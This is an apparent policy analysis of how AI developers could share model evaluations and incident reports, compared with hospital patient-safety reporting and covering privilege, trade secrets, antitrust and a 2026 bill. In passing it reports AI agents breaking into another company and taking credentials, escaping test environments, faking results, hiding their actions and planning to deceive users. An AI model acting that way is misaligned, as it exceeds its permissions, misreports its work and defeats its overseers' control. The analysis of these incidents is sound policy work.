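Even with a lawful way to share the patient's data, people at Ashby would still fear that a claimant's lawyer will obtain the hospital's own investigation. In the United States, Congress addressed this risk with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital signs a contract with a patient safety organisation, which acts as a hub for its members. The hospital's reports to that organisation are then privileged, so a court will not normally order their release or admit them as evidence. The federal government lists these organisations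 but does not fund them for this work, and insurers, regulators and accreditors cannot become one.

Secrest Wardle's *Practical Considerations Arising from the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act* (2023) notes that the Act overrides the states' inconsistent rules on peer-review privilege, but only for material that meets its conditions. Guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016), explains how a hospital meets those conditions.

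1. The hospital sets up a separate system for material that it intends to report to the patient safety organisation.
2. Staff document what they collect there. The privilege applies from that point, so nobody has to rush a half-finished analysis out of the building to protect it.
3. Until the hospital reports an item, it can take the item out, for instance because a regulator needs it. It must record the removal and the date, and the item loses its privilege.
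4. After reporting, the hospital can no longer take the item out. If a regulator later wants the same analysis, the hospital can produce a new one from unprivileged records, or look for an exception in the Act.

Medical records, bills and other original records never become privileged. For most other documents, privilege depends on why they were prepared. A nurse's written account is privileged if the hospital prepared it solely for the patient safety organisation, but not if it prepared the same account for its claims department. In either case, the nurse can testify about what she saw. If Ashby were in the United States, a claimant could still obtain the printer logs, but not an analysis of them prepared for the patient safety organisation.

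The privilege also excludes records that a law or regulator requires, and this exclusion can be broad. HHS gives the example of Kentucky, which requires hospitals to keep incident investigation reports. Some hospitals had tried to avoid the exclusion by keeping required records only in the protected system, or by copying them into it and destroying the originals. In response, HHS declared in 2016 that such records are not privileged, although it had earlier indicated that a copy would stay protected if the original was lost. It advises hospitals to keep required records in a separate system.

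Courts disagree about which patient safety records are privileged. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court held that incident reports required by state law were not privileged, even though the hospital had placed them in its patient safety system. *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a brief from the HHS inspector general, reports that conflicting state decisions have confused hospitals. A lawyer who advises in this field told the inspectors that some courts define protected records more narrowly than Congress intended.

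The confidentiality rules that come with the privilege also bind the hospital. It may disclose privileged material only under the Act's exceptions, such as authorisation from every provider the material identifies. HHS's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008), the rule that put the Act into effect, sets out fines for knowing or reckless breaches. A hospital that wants to warn others directly should write its alert from the printer logs and other unprivileged records before its only good account of the fault is a privileged one.

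HHS OIG found in 2019 that more than half of acute care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those valued the relationship. About a quarter had trouble with uncertainty over the legal protections. In 2023, 108 patient safety organisations were listed. Of the 74 that answered a government survey, 44 worked with hospitals, with a median of 47 each.

National learning has gone much less well. Congress also provided for a national database to combine the organisations' data, but participation is voluntary, and only three of the organisations contributed in 2022. Together they sent 200,110 reports, but one organisation told the inspectors that it alone collects 500,000 a year. Only about half of those working with hospitals use the standard format that the database accepts, and the analysis they get back is too general to justify converting their data. Some hospitals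 also fear that the government will punish them for what they report, although a contractor removes identifying details before any official sees the data.

There is little evidence that the programme reduces harm. Studies have found improvements at hospitals working with particular organisations, but few have examined the programme as a whole. Harm affected 27% of hospitalised patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, in 2008, and 25% in 2018. Too much else changed in those years for the figures to measure the programme's effect, but they rule out a dramatic success. The inspectors also found that hospitals' own systems had missed 49% of harmful events, which limits what hospitals can report.

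In contrast to the hospitals, patient advocates complain that the privilege is strong enough to hide mistakes. Experts at one advocacy group told HHS OIG that hospitals may report an event solely to keep the details from the patient's family, but HHS OIG did not establish whether this happens. In its brief, HHS OIG criticises the programme for giving patients almost no part in the work. Most of the five organisations it interviewed refused reports from patients.

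By March 2026, HHS OIG had closed its recommendations on involving patients and on explaining how the database protects and uses data. Two others, on coordinating with other safety programmes and using newer technology, were still open. OIG suggests, for example, a federated system, in which each organisation runs the same query on its own records and sends back only the results. This would remove much of the need to convert or transfer data, and hospitals would keep their event reports.

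### Contracts between drug companies

Drug companies have a stronger reason to share, because they cannot meet their own legal duties without each other's reports. Two companies that develop or sell a medicine together sign a pharmacovigilance agreement, a standing contract to exchange reports of suspected adverse reactions. In the EU, the company that holds a medicine's licence must report serious reactions within 15 days of receiving the information, and others within 90. If a patient in Spain reports a reaction to the local distributor, the licence holder in Germany needs to know in time to file. Under European guidelines, companies should therefore have detailed agreements on who sends what, by when, and who reports to the regulator, so that the regulator does not receive the same case twice.

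In *Pharmacovigilance Agreements*, Singer, Pileggi and colleagues (2023) collected the reporting deadlines in 378 agreements from 18 large companies, in what they believe is the first survey of its kind. Among agreements that covered reports of deaths or life-threatening reactions suspected to be caused by a clinical trial drug, 79% set a deadline of four or five days. For other serious reactions in trials, about 70% allowed eight to ten days.

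Deadlines varied far more for medicines already on sale. For non-serious reactions, common deadlines ranged from one to 60 days, which Singer and colleagues attribute partly to differing readings of the rules. Companies also do not always agree on when the deadline period starts. Japan allows it to start when the Japanese partner receives a report, while other countries count from the day the first company learned of it. An agreement covering several countries usually has to meet the strictest country's rule.

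Contracts for sharing medicine safety reports involve both patient data and commercial interests. Each report concerns a patient's reaction, and the duty to monitor a medicine's safety gives both companies a reason to handle it apart from their contract. The commercial deal has a separate contract, so a dispute over royalties need not reopen the terms for safety reports. A company that leaves reporting to its partner still answers to the regulator for its own obligations. For that reason, a distributor with no reporting duty of its own often has to pass on what it hears especially quickly.

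Negotiation is still slow. Companies rarely disclose how they process reports internally, so each side proposes deadlines that suit its own staff and has little idea why the other side's differ. Singer and colleagues, who work for drug companies, published their figures partly to make negotiation easier. They surveyed the deadlines that companies had agreed, but not how often companies met them or whether patients were safer as a result.

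Corran and its rivals have no comparable reason to sign, because each can usually file its required reports without hearing from a competitor.

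## What makes AI model evaluations and incident details hard to share

Corran doesn't need a patient's permission to describe its jailbreak, as a hospital might to describe an incident. It owns most of its evaluations and incident records and could in principle send them all to its rivals. It has commercial and legal reasons not to, which are stronger for some parts of an evaluation than for others.

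### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose Corran wants to know, before releasing its next model, whether the model can carry out a cyberattack. Its testers write 200 hacking tasks with known solutions, connect the model to software tools and let it make several attempts at each task.

Evaluation tasks and their solutions are expensive to write and lose most of their value if they leak. A model that saw the solutions in training can score well from memory, so its score is a poor measure of what it can do. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get this kind of material. Tasks on hacking or weapons can also help an attacker directly by showing which steps experts consider difficult.

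Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. Two teams can get very different scores from the same model if one is better at elicitation, so a rival needs to know Corran's method to interpret Corran's result. The rival could also use the method to get more out of its own model. METR (2026), the nonprofit evaluator that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, publishes the agent software it uses in tests, but for each evaluation it makes a secret copy that only the people working on that evaluation can open.

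Transcripts reveal more than any other part of an evaluation or incident record. They show what the model did at every step and often include its written reasoning, which a competitor could use to train its own model. They are also very long, which makes it hard to remove secrets before sharing them. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their warning that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A developer that used AI agents to remove secrets from its transcripts would have to expect some mistakes.

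Competitors who see an unreleased model's evaluation scores learn how good it is and that its release may be near. METR gives each such model a random animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and its staff refer to the "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows which company they mean. Under METR's policy, staff should keep sensitive details out of calendar event titles, which appear on the screens outside meeting rooms. They should also avoid confirming that they *don't* have access to a model, because each denial narrows down which models they do have access to.

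The findings about safeguards record which attacks succeeded and what the monitoring missed. Other safeguard teams and attackers would both learn the most from these findings.

A test in Corran's own laboratory involves no members of the public, but if customers have used the jailbreak, the evidence is in the logs of real conversations, which may contain names, health problems or an employer's unpublished code. Corran needs a lawful basis for sharing the personal data in those logs, much as Ashby does. Even keeping the logs can lead to legal disputes. Some of the eight US states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 object to its retaining data from under-age users, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*.

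### Trade secrets and the owner's consent

Elicitation methods, test tasks and safeguard designs can qualify as trade secrets under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. An owner that shares a secret under a confidentiality contract keeps the protection, because the recipient has a duty not to pass it on. Sharing without such a duty can end the protection permanently. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right in it.

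Corran therefore needs a signed contract before it sends anything valuable. If it has a standing agreement with its rivals, the contract is already in place when the jailbreak is discovered. Otherwise its lawyers have to negotiate confidentiality terms while the rivals' models remain vulnerable to the jailbreak.

The contract lets Corran sue if the secret gets out, but it cannot make the information secret again. It also does not stop a recipient from discovering the same thing independently, which is legal. A rival already working on a similar safeguard may therefore not want to see Corran's design, in case Corran later accuses it of copying. It may prefer an alert that describes the weakness but leaves out the fix.

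Consent is much simpler for Corran than for a hospital, because trade secret law protects Corran itself. An authorised manager can agree to one release, attach conditions to it and refuse the next.

METR relied on this kind of consent for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger that AI agents inside the companies that develop them might start operating without permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to a wide range of unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which of its own non-public information could appear in the public version. No statute required any of this, and the companies did not need permission from each other.

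This kind of consent is easy to withdraw. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave the pilot and METR would not tell anyone it had left. METR acknowledges that it offered this option partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

### What customers and evaluators have a say in

Corran needs other parties' consent to release some of the data it holds. Developers commonly promise to keep business customers' prompts and documents confidential. If the jailbreak first appeared in a bank's account, Corran might need the bank's agreement before showing the transcript to a competitor. It could avoid the problem by reproducing the jailbreak on a test account and sharing that transcript instead.

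When an outside organisation runs an evaluation, it may own the tasks while the developer controls access to the model and its answers. Both may have to agree before a third party can see the full results. Their contract also determines how much the evaluator itself can see.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators may get source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on the evaluation. The terms differ by evaluator. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

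OpenAI kept considerable control over outside evaluators' access. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", and that Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages.

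Critics compare these terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, and the terms fall short of that promise. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo secured one term that other sharing agreements could copy, which allows it to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Readers of its reports can then judge how much the evaluators were unable to see, without OpenAI having to reveal its secrets.

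### Material that could help an attacker

Details of a jailbreak are hard to share because a leak could harm people who have never used the affected model, whereas a leaked patient record mainly harms the patient. An attacker could also use the same method against other companies' models. Redaction helps only up to a point, because a safeguard team has to reproduce the jailbreak to test its defences, and a description detailed enough for that would also let an attacker use it.

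Incident files can also contain passwords that still work. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents that attacked Hugging Face also obtained secret keys and credentials inside OpenAI, which exposed some of its internal data to the public internet. A company should change every credential in such a file before showing it to anyone, including its own lawyers and outside investigators.

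Export controls can restrict sharing even within one office, because US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* that a bipartisan group of House members had written that the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 appeared to be "a significant new application" of export controls. The members also asked whether other AI companies should expect similar treatment.

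US controls on technology for developing intrusion software exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. This exemption fits a conventional software flaw more clearly than it fits a method of persuading a model to misbehave. Before Corran sends its method abroad, or to a rival team with foreign members, it needs an export lawyer's opinion. Under a standing agreement, it can get an opinion in advance for a whole class of material, but an order aimed at a single model could suddenly make that opinion out of date.

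### Lawsuits and investigations

Corran's lawyers will probably worry most about who might later demand the documents. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. The agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC polices unfair and deceptive practices, so an internal account of a failed safeguard is especially damaging if the company has advertised the product as safe.

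Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

The investigation also reaches organisations that receive incident data. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) cites a senior FTC official who told Reuters that the investigation covers METR, which both companies have used to analyse incidents. The agency plans to send demands to third-party AI organisations later. If a hub held reports from six developers, an investigator could obtain all of them with one demand.

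Officials can also have more than one role in the same incident. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which announced in October that AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix them. A company that complies could be alerting the head of an agency that is already investigating it.

In lawsuits against OpenAI, state governments have cited incidents that the company disclosed. Iowa and Nebraska cite the Hugging Face attack, according to Engadget. The Kansas complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, lists behaviour that OpenAI "recently admitted", including agents that hacked other companies and planned how to deceive their users. California sued in November and counted 80 incidents that it said showed a loss of control, ITPro reports.

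Even if Corran kept quiet, the FTC could demand its internal documents, and a court could order it to produce them in a lawsuit. Sharing creates extra copies in places Corran does not control, and it also creates a risk for the recipients. A rival that has received Corran's alert can no longer say it did not know about the weakness, and a claimant will ask what the rival did next.

US law grants a legal privilege to the analyses that hospitals send to patient safety organisations, but it does not appear to give AI incident analyses comparable protection. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt incident reports from public records requests, but this does not stop a court or an investigator from demanding the developer's own files.

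The protections available to any company are a poor substitute:

- Attorney–client privilege can cover an analysis that Corran's lawyers need in order to advise it, but Corran may lose the privilege by giving the analysis to a rival. Courts make an exception for parties with a common legal interest, and a shared wish to make models safer may not count as one.
- Some companies have argued for a privilege for honest self-criticism. In *FTC v. TRW* (1980), a federal appeals court observed that courts had consistently refused to apply it when a government agency wanted the documents.
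- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from being sued for sharing technical signs of a cyber threat in the ways it allows. It does not turn an incident analysis into privileged material, and many AI failures are not cyber threats. The Act was due to expire in September 2025 and has since depended on extensions, so anyone relying on it should check that it is still in force.

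Without a privilege, Corran's best precaution is to write two documents. An alert for rivals describes the weakness and how to test for it. A separate analysis of who missed what and why stays with Corran and its lawyers. Rivals therefore miss some useful lessons about causes. A new privilege might make it safer to share them, but it would also make it harder for injured people and state attorneys general to prove their cases. Patient advocates already make this complaint about the hospital version.

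### Why removing the name protects less

A hub could protect Corran by removing its name from the alert, much as a hospital removes a patient's name, but this works badly in a small industry. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists only six members of the Frontier Model Forum. If one of them receives another member's anonymous report, it has only five candidates for the source. In Ashby's group of 31 hospitals, the recipient would have 30.

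A few technical details can reveal which of the five companies had the incident. Suppose a report says that the failure involved a coding agent, that it happened the week before a major release, and that the model's weights are available to download. If the first detail rules out two companies and the second rules out two more, the recipient can identify the company without the third. Three yes-or-no facts are enough to identify one company out of five if each fact splits the remaining candidates as evenly as possible. An engineer would usually need more than three facts to reproduce a failure, so a report detailed enough for that purpose may also identify the company.

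Recipients can also identify a report's source by elimination if they share information. If two of them tell each other that the report is not theirs, four candidates remain, and if all five do so, only the source is left. METR's rule against denying that it has access to a model guards against the same kind of inference. Adding members to the group would help only if they could plausibly have had the same failure, and few companies build frontier models.

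Totals also reveal information about the companies behind them. If six companies each tell a hub how many times their agents escaped a test environment, and the hub publishes a total of twelve, a company that reported nine can work out that the other five reported three between them. With only two contributors, each would learn the other's exact figure.

### Proposals for anonymised and pooled sharing

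More sharing in some form has plenty of support. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank ways of improving AI security. Trusted systems for sharing information about threats, incidents and lessons came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Several of the people behind the study disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, though information sharing is not among the recommendations they identify as closest to their own business.

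In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose a hub, set up through the Department of Homeland Security, where frontier developers and national security agencies would share threat intelligence. The hub would suit reports of outside attacks, such as a foreign government trying to tamper with training data, because the victim has less to be embarrassed about. A developer might hesitate to report an embarrassing failure of its own to a hub with government members.

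Felstead prefers direct arrangements between developers, including for disclosing incidents and near misses, because they allow closer technical work than an intermediary does. Competition law may discourage companies from making such arrangements. Felstead also notes that very few details of how the Forum's members share information are public, so outsiders cannot tell how well the Forum conceals the source of a report, or whether it tries to.

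METR's pilot is the best available test of pooling, and it produced information that no single company could have published. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the resulting report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping test environments, faking results or hiding what they had done. The report showed that the problem affected more than one developer.

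The companies' right to redact or anonymise their information made the public report less informative. METR says it removed "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, and mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, so a regulator or customer could not learn from the report which developer had the weakest monitoring. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, a condition METR had sometimes had to accept in earlier work.

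Pooled reports help show patterns, but anonymity becomes impractical when someone has to find the cause of a serious incident. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. An investigator with that access will know whose model it is, so the developer has to rely on the investigator's discretion and on limits to what they may publish.

Some in the industry object to making this access compulsory. In June 2026 the two representatives who later introduced the FRONTIER Act circulated a broader draft bill that would require outside audits of large developers. A policy director at the trade group NetChoice said the bill's auditing and data-sharing requirements could put trade secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The head of the Alliance for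 Secure AI Action, a watchdog group, replied that going without the auditors would be riskier. The trade-secret objection is a good reason to vet auditors and limit what they publish, but a weaker reason to have no auditors, since four of the largest developers have already shown METR their unreleased models.

### Trusting the recipient

METR earns some of that trust through its own controls. It has six levels of confidentiality, checks the backgrounds of new staff, rehearses awkward questions with them and keeps a log of slips and near misses. It also has no competing model to sell, as a rival developer would.

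The Fable 5 affair shows why a developer might hesitate to give a rival the same material. Researchers at Amazon, which sells competing models through its Bedrock platform, were among those who had jailbroken Anthropic's model. Fortune (2026) quotes an analyst who thought Amazon would often "view Anthropic as the enemy". Fortune adds that some reports suggest Amazon took its findings to Anthropic before going to the White House, as a responsible researcher would. But the government's response took the model off the market, and a company in Corran's position could reasonably fear the same result whatever the recipient's motives.

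Hospitals have less to fear from each other in this respect, although they face stricter limits on what they may send.

| | Patient records | Model evaluations and incident details |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interest is at stake? | The patient's | Mainly the developer's; also users, customers and possible victims of an attack |
| Who can consent? | The patient, or a law allows sharing without consent | The developer, except for material that users, customers or evaluators have rights over |
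| Can the hub remove identity? | Often, though unusual cases remain recognisable | Rarely, if the report is detailed enough to act on and the group is small |
| What does a leak cost? | Loss of privacy for the patient; penalties for the hospital | Lost trade secrets; a working method in an attacker's hands |
| What legal protection is there? | In the US, a privilege for analyses prepared for a patient safety organisation | No comparable privilege; trade secrets survive disclosure under a confidentiality contract |
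| Why trust the recipient? | Professional duties, regulation and a shared interest in patient care | Contract terms, security controls and past conduct; a rival may profit from misuse |

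## Checking competition law before rival developers share

Competition law (called antitrust law in the US) limits what Corran may arrange with a rival developer, even one it trusts with its secrets. A technical warning about the jailbreak is very unlikely to break that law, but a promise that everyone will hold back new models until they have fixed the flaw might well break it. Two safeguard teams on a call could go from sharing the warning to making that promise without noticing. Ashby faces little risk because its alert to other hospitals contains nothing about prices or plans.

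### When an exchange breaks US law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, but courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes two tests for whether a restraint is unreasonable. Competitors who fix prices, rig bids, divide up a market or agree to restrict output break the law "per se", meaning a court will not consider whether the agreement did any good. Most other arrangements come under the "rule of reason", where the court weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

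US courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that even an exchange of prices does not always harm competition. But companies that know each other's plans can compete less hard without ever agreeing to. A developer that knows no rival will release a better model before June can take its time, or charge more. Competing less hard in this way is easier in an industry with few competitors, such as frontier AI. A court may also treat the exchange as evidence of a secret agreement.

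Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive price bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Holland & Knight doubt that any safety argument would save an agreement whose only purpose was to restrict output. A court would view companies very differently if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable.

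For Corran, the risks are roughly these:

| What Corran might tell a rival | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How the jailbreak works and how to test for it | Low | It is technical, and each recipient decides alone what to do |
| Which accounts used it | Low to moderate | It helps detection, but a joint decision to ban the accounts could be a boycott |
| Test scores of a released model | Low | Customers can test the model themselves |
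| Test scores of an unreleased model | Moderate to high | They give away commercial plans |
| Release dates, training budgets, prices | High | Companies compete on these |
| "We'll wait if you will" | Very high | A court may call it a restriction of output |

Suppose the first draft of Corran's alert mentions that the red team found the jailbreak while preparing a model for release in March. The rivals don't need that detail to test their own safeguards, so Corran should delete it. If every rival then reads the alert and decides on its own to delay its next model, the companies have not agreed to anything.

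### What the agencies have said

The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce US federal antitrust law, found in 2014 that some companies would not share cyber threat information with competitors because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies responded with a joint policy statement saying that properly designed sharing "is not likely to raise antitrust concerns", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and FTC State that Antitrust is Not a Roadblock* (2014). They distinguished technical information, such as the signature of a malicious program, from information about prices and output. They also expected companies to have safeguards that limit the exchange of competitively sensitive information, according to Cadwalader's *DOJ and FTC Release Joint Antitrust Policy Statement* (2014).

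A jailbreak alert resembles the cybersecurity information that the FTC and DOJ had in mind in their 2014 antitrust policy statement. An analysis published by Mondaq draws the same comparison for model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques, but not for discussions of capabilities, release timing or the pace of development. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) points out that the statement provides no "safe harbor". Private plaintiffs and states can therefore still sue a company that follows it.

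In December 2024 the FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew their more general guidance, the 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They said the guidelines did not account for technologies such as AI and algorithmic pricing, and risked creating safe harbours with no basis in statute, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). The FTC voted 3–2 to withdraw them. Its two Republican members dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission.

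The agencies are writing a replacement, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) noted in July. In September 2026 Stanley Woodward, who heads the DOJ's antitrust division, said the government was considering updating the cybersecurity statement to cover AI threats, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Neither agency appears to have issued new guidance by early December.

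### Asking for approval in advance

A company can request a business review letter from the DOJ, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the company's proposed conduct. The company describes its plan in writing before starting it and answers the department's questions. The DOJ normally publishes both the request and its reply. The reply does not bind private plaintiffs. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions.

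This is per-request approval, but a regulator makes the decision instead of the data holder. In Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane object that the process often takes months, which is too slow for urgent collaboration.

Corran could wait that long before signing a contract, though not before sending an alert. If the parties to a standing agreement submit it for review, a single letter would cover every alert within its terms. They would need another letter if they later wanted to exchange something they had not described, such as the scores of unreleased models. The 2014 statement drew on a letter of this kind from 2000, in which the DOJ told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for electricity companies, that it did not intend to challenge a plan for exchanging cybersecurity information.

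Two older statutes offer partial alternatives. Under one of them, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, qualifying joint ventures and standards bodies that notify the agencies get rule-of-reason treatment and a limit on damages. Schnabel and Crane think the Act will rarely help AI researchers, who need to talk informally and at short notice. It might suit a hub whose members have already signed a contract for joint safety research.

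Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives stronger protection to voluntary agreements that the president initiates for national defence. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* explains that the attorney general must first find that a less restrictive arrangement would not achieve the same purpose, and that the agreement must ordinarily be public. President Trump has authorised the use of Section 708 twice in his second term, for munitions and nuclear energy. No published court decision has tested how far the protection goes.

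### The European position

EU law makes much the same distinction in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and has no special exemption for AI safety. Companies must judge for themselves whether the benefits of cooperating justify any restriction of competition. A single meeting can break the rules if one company discloses its commercial plans and the others accept the information without objecting.

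The closest European precedent for an agreement on the pace of AI development is probably the European Commission's 2021 decision to fine Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. The two companies and Daimler had used technical meetings to agree not to clean exhaust gases from diesel cars better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission told the companies that some of their other joint work, such as standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid, raised no concern.

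### What the 2015 cyber law protects

The 2014 statement left enough doubt that Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015. Under the Act, companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose, or by helping each other use them. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) notes that the Act's liability protections also cover sharing with the federal government, which runs an automated exchange for this. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat. Schnabel and Crane think the Act may not have changed what was legal very much, but that it made the law far clearer.

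The Act's definitions concern attacks on information systems. An indicator can describe a way to defeat a security control, and Corran could argue that its jailbreak is one. The argument is weaker for a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon, because the weapon would harm people without necessarily harming a computer system. It is weaker still for a model that deceives its own developer during a test. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call he could make a good case that the definitions cover much of what is needed for AI. He would still like Congress to update them, for example to include distillation (copying a model by training another on its outputs).

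The Act's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since extended it only for short periods, through bills that fund the government. The Act has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

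With six days left, on 5 December, Congress did not appear to have renewed it. It has two obvious vehicles:

- Another funding bill could extend the Act for a few months. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reports that negotiators are discussing one that would last until late March. Congress would have to include the Act in it.
- The annual defence bill could extend the Act through 2035. The House version does so and adds a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate voted in July not to begin debate on the defence bill, and Lau and colleagues described the final text as still open to additions on 1 December.

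Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has been the obstacle to a long extension. He wants to attach an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Democrats won the Senate in November, so he will lose the chair in January, which may make a long extension easier.

The damage from this uncertainty seems modest so far. Daniel said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing among existing participants, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. A lapse removes a statutory defence and leaves companies with the ordinary law that applied in 2014, but it does not make sharing illegal.

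A standing agreement that relies on such a statute needs terms for the day it expires:

1. The agreement identifies which kinds of release depend on the statute. Lawyers can then clear the others, such as a purely technical alert, under ordinary antitrust law.
2. If the statute lapses, the parties stop only the releases that depend on it. The agreement stays in force, so nobody has to negotiate it again when Congress renews the law.
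3. The parties record when they sent each item. The 2015 Act continues to protect sharing that took place before it expired, so the date could decide a case.
4. Nobody counts on retroactive protection. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, introduced a bill to cover the first lapse after the fact, but a company that shares during a lapse cannot know whether Congress will do this.

### The bill to protect AI safety sharing

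On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Two House members, one from each party, did the same there. The bill would create an antitrust exemption, a statute under which defined cooperation between competitors does not break competition law. It covers six risks:

1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an organisation that one of them controls, steals, distils, develops or uses AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
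2. AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health.
4. AI substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, control or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the outcomes above.
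6. AI is open to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of one of those outcomes, or that benefits one of the four countries.

These categories fit AI incidents much better than the 2015 definitions, though they leave out many ordinary harms.

| Incident | Under the 2015 Act | Under the 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak that gives real help with cyberattacks | Arguable | Probably covered |
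| Jailbreak that gives real help with a biological weapon | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Agents escape a test and attack another company | Covers the attack; less clearly why the agents did it | Probably covered |
| Chinese company distils an American model | Doubtful | Covered if the threat to national security is significant |
| Chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice | Not covered | Not covered |

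Section 3 would let companies exchange information, or help each other with software, data or staff, in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk. They would not have to tell the government. "Exclusive" allows other purposes if they make up no more than an insubstantial part of the action. Corran's alert would probably qualify, but a meeting that moved from the alert to Corran's sales plans probably would not.

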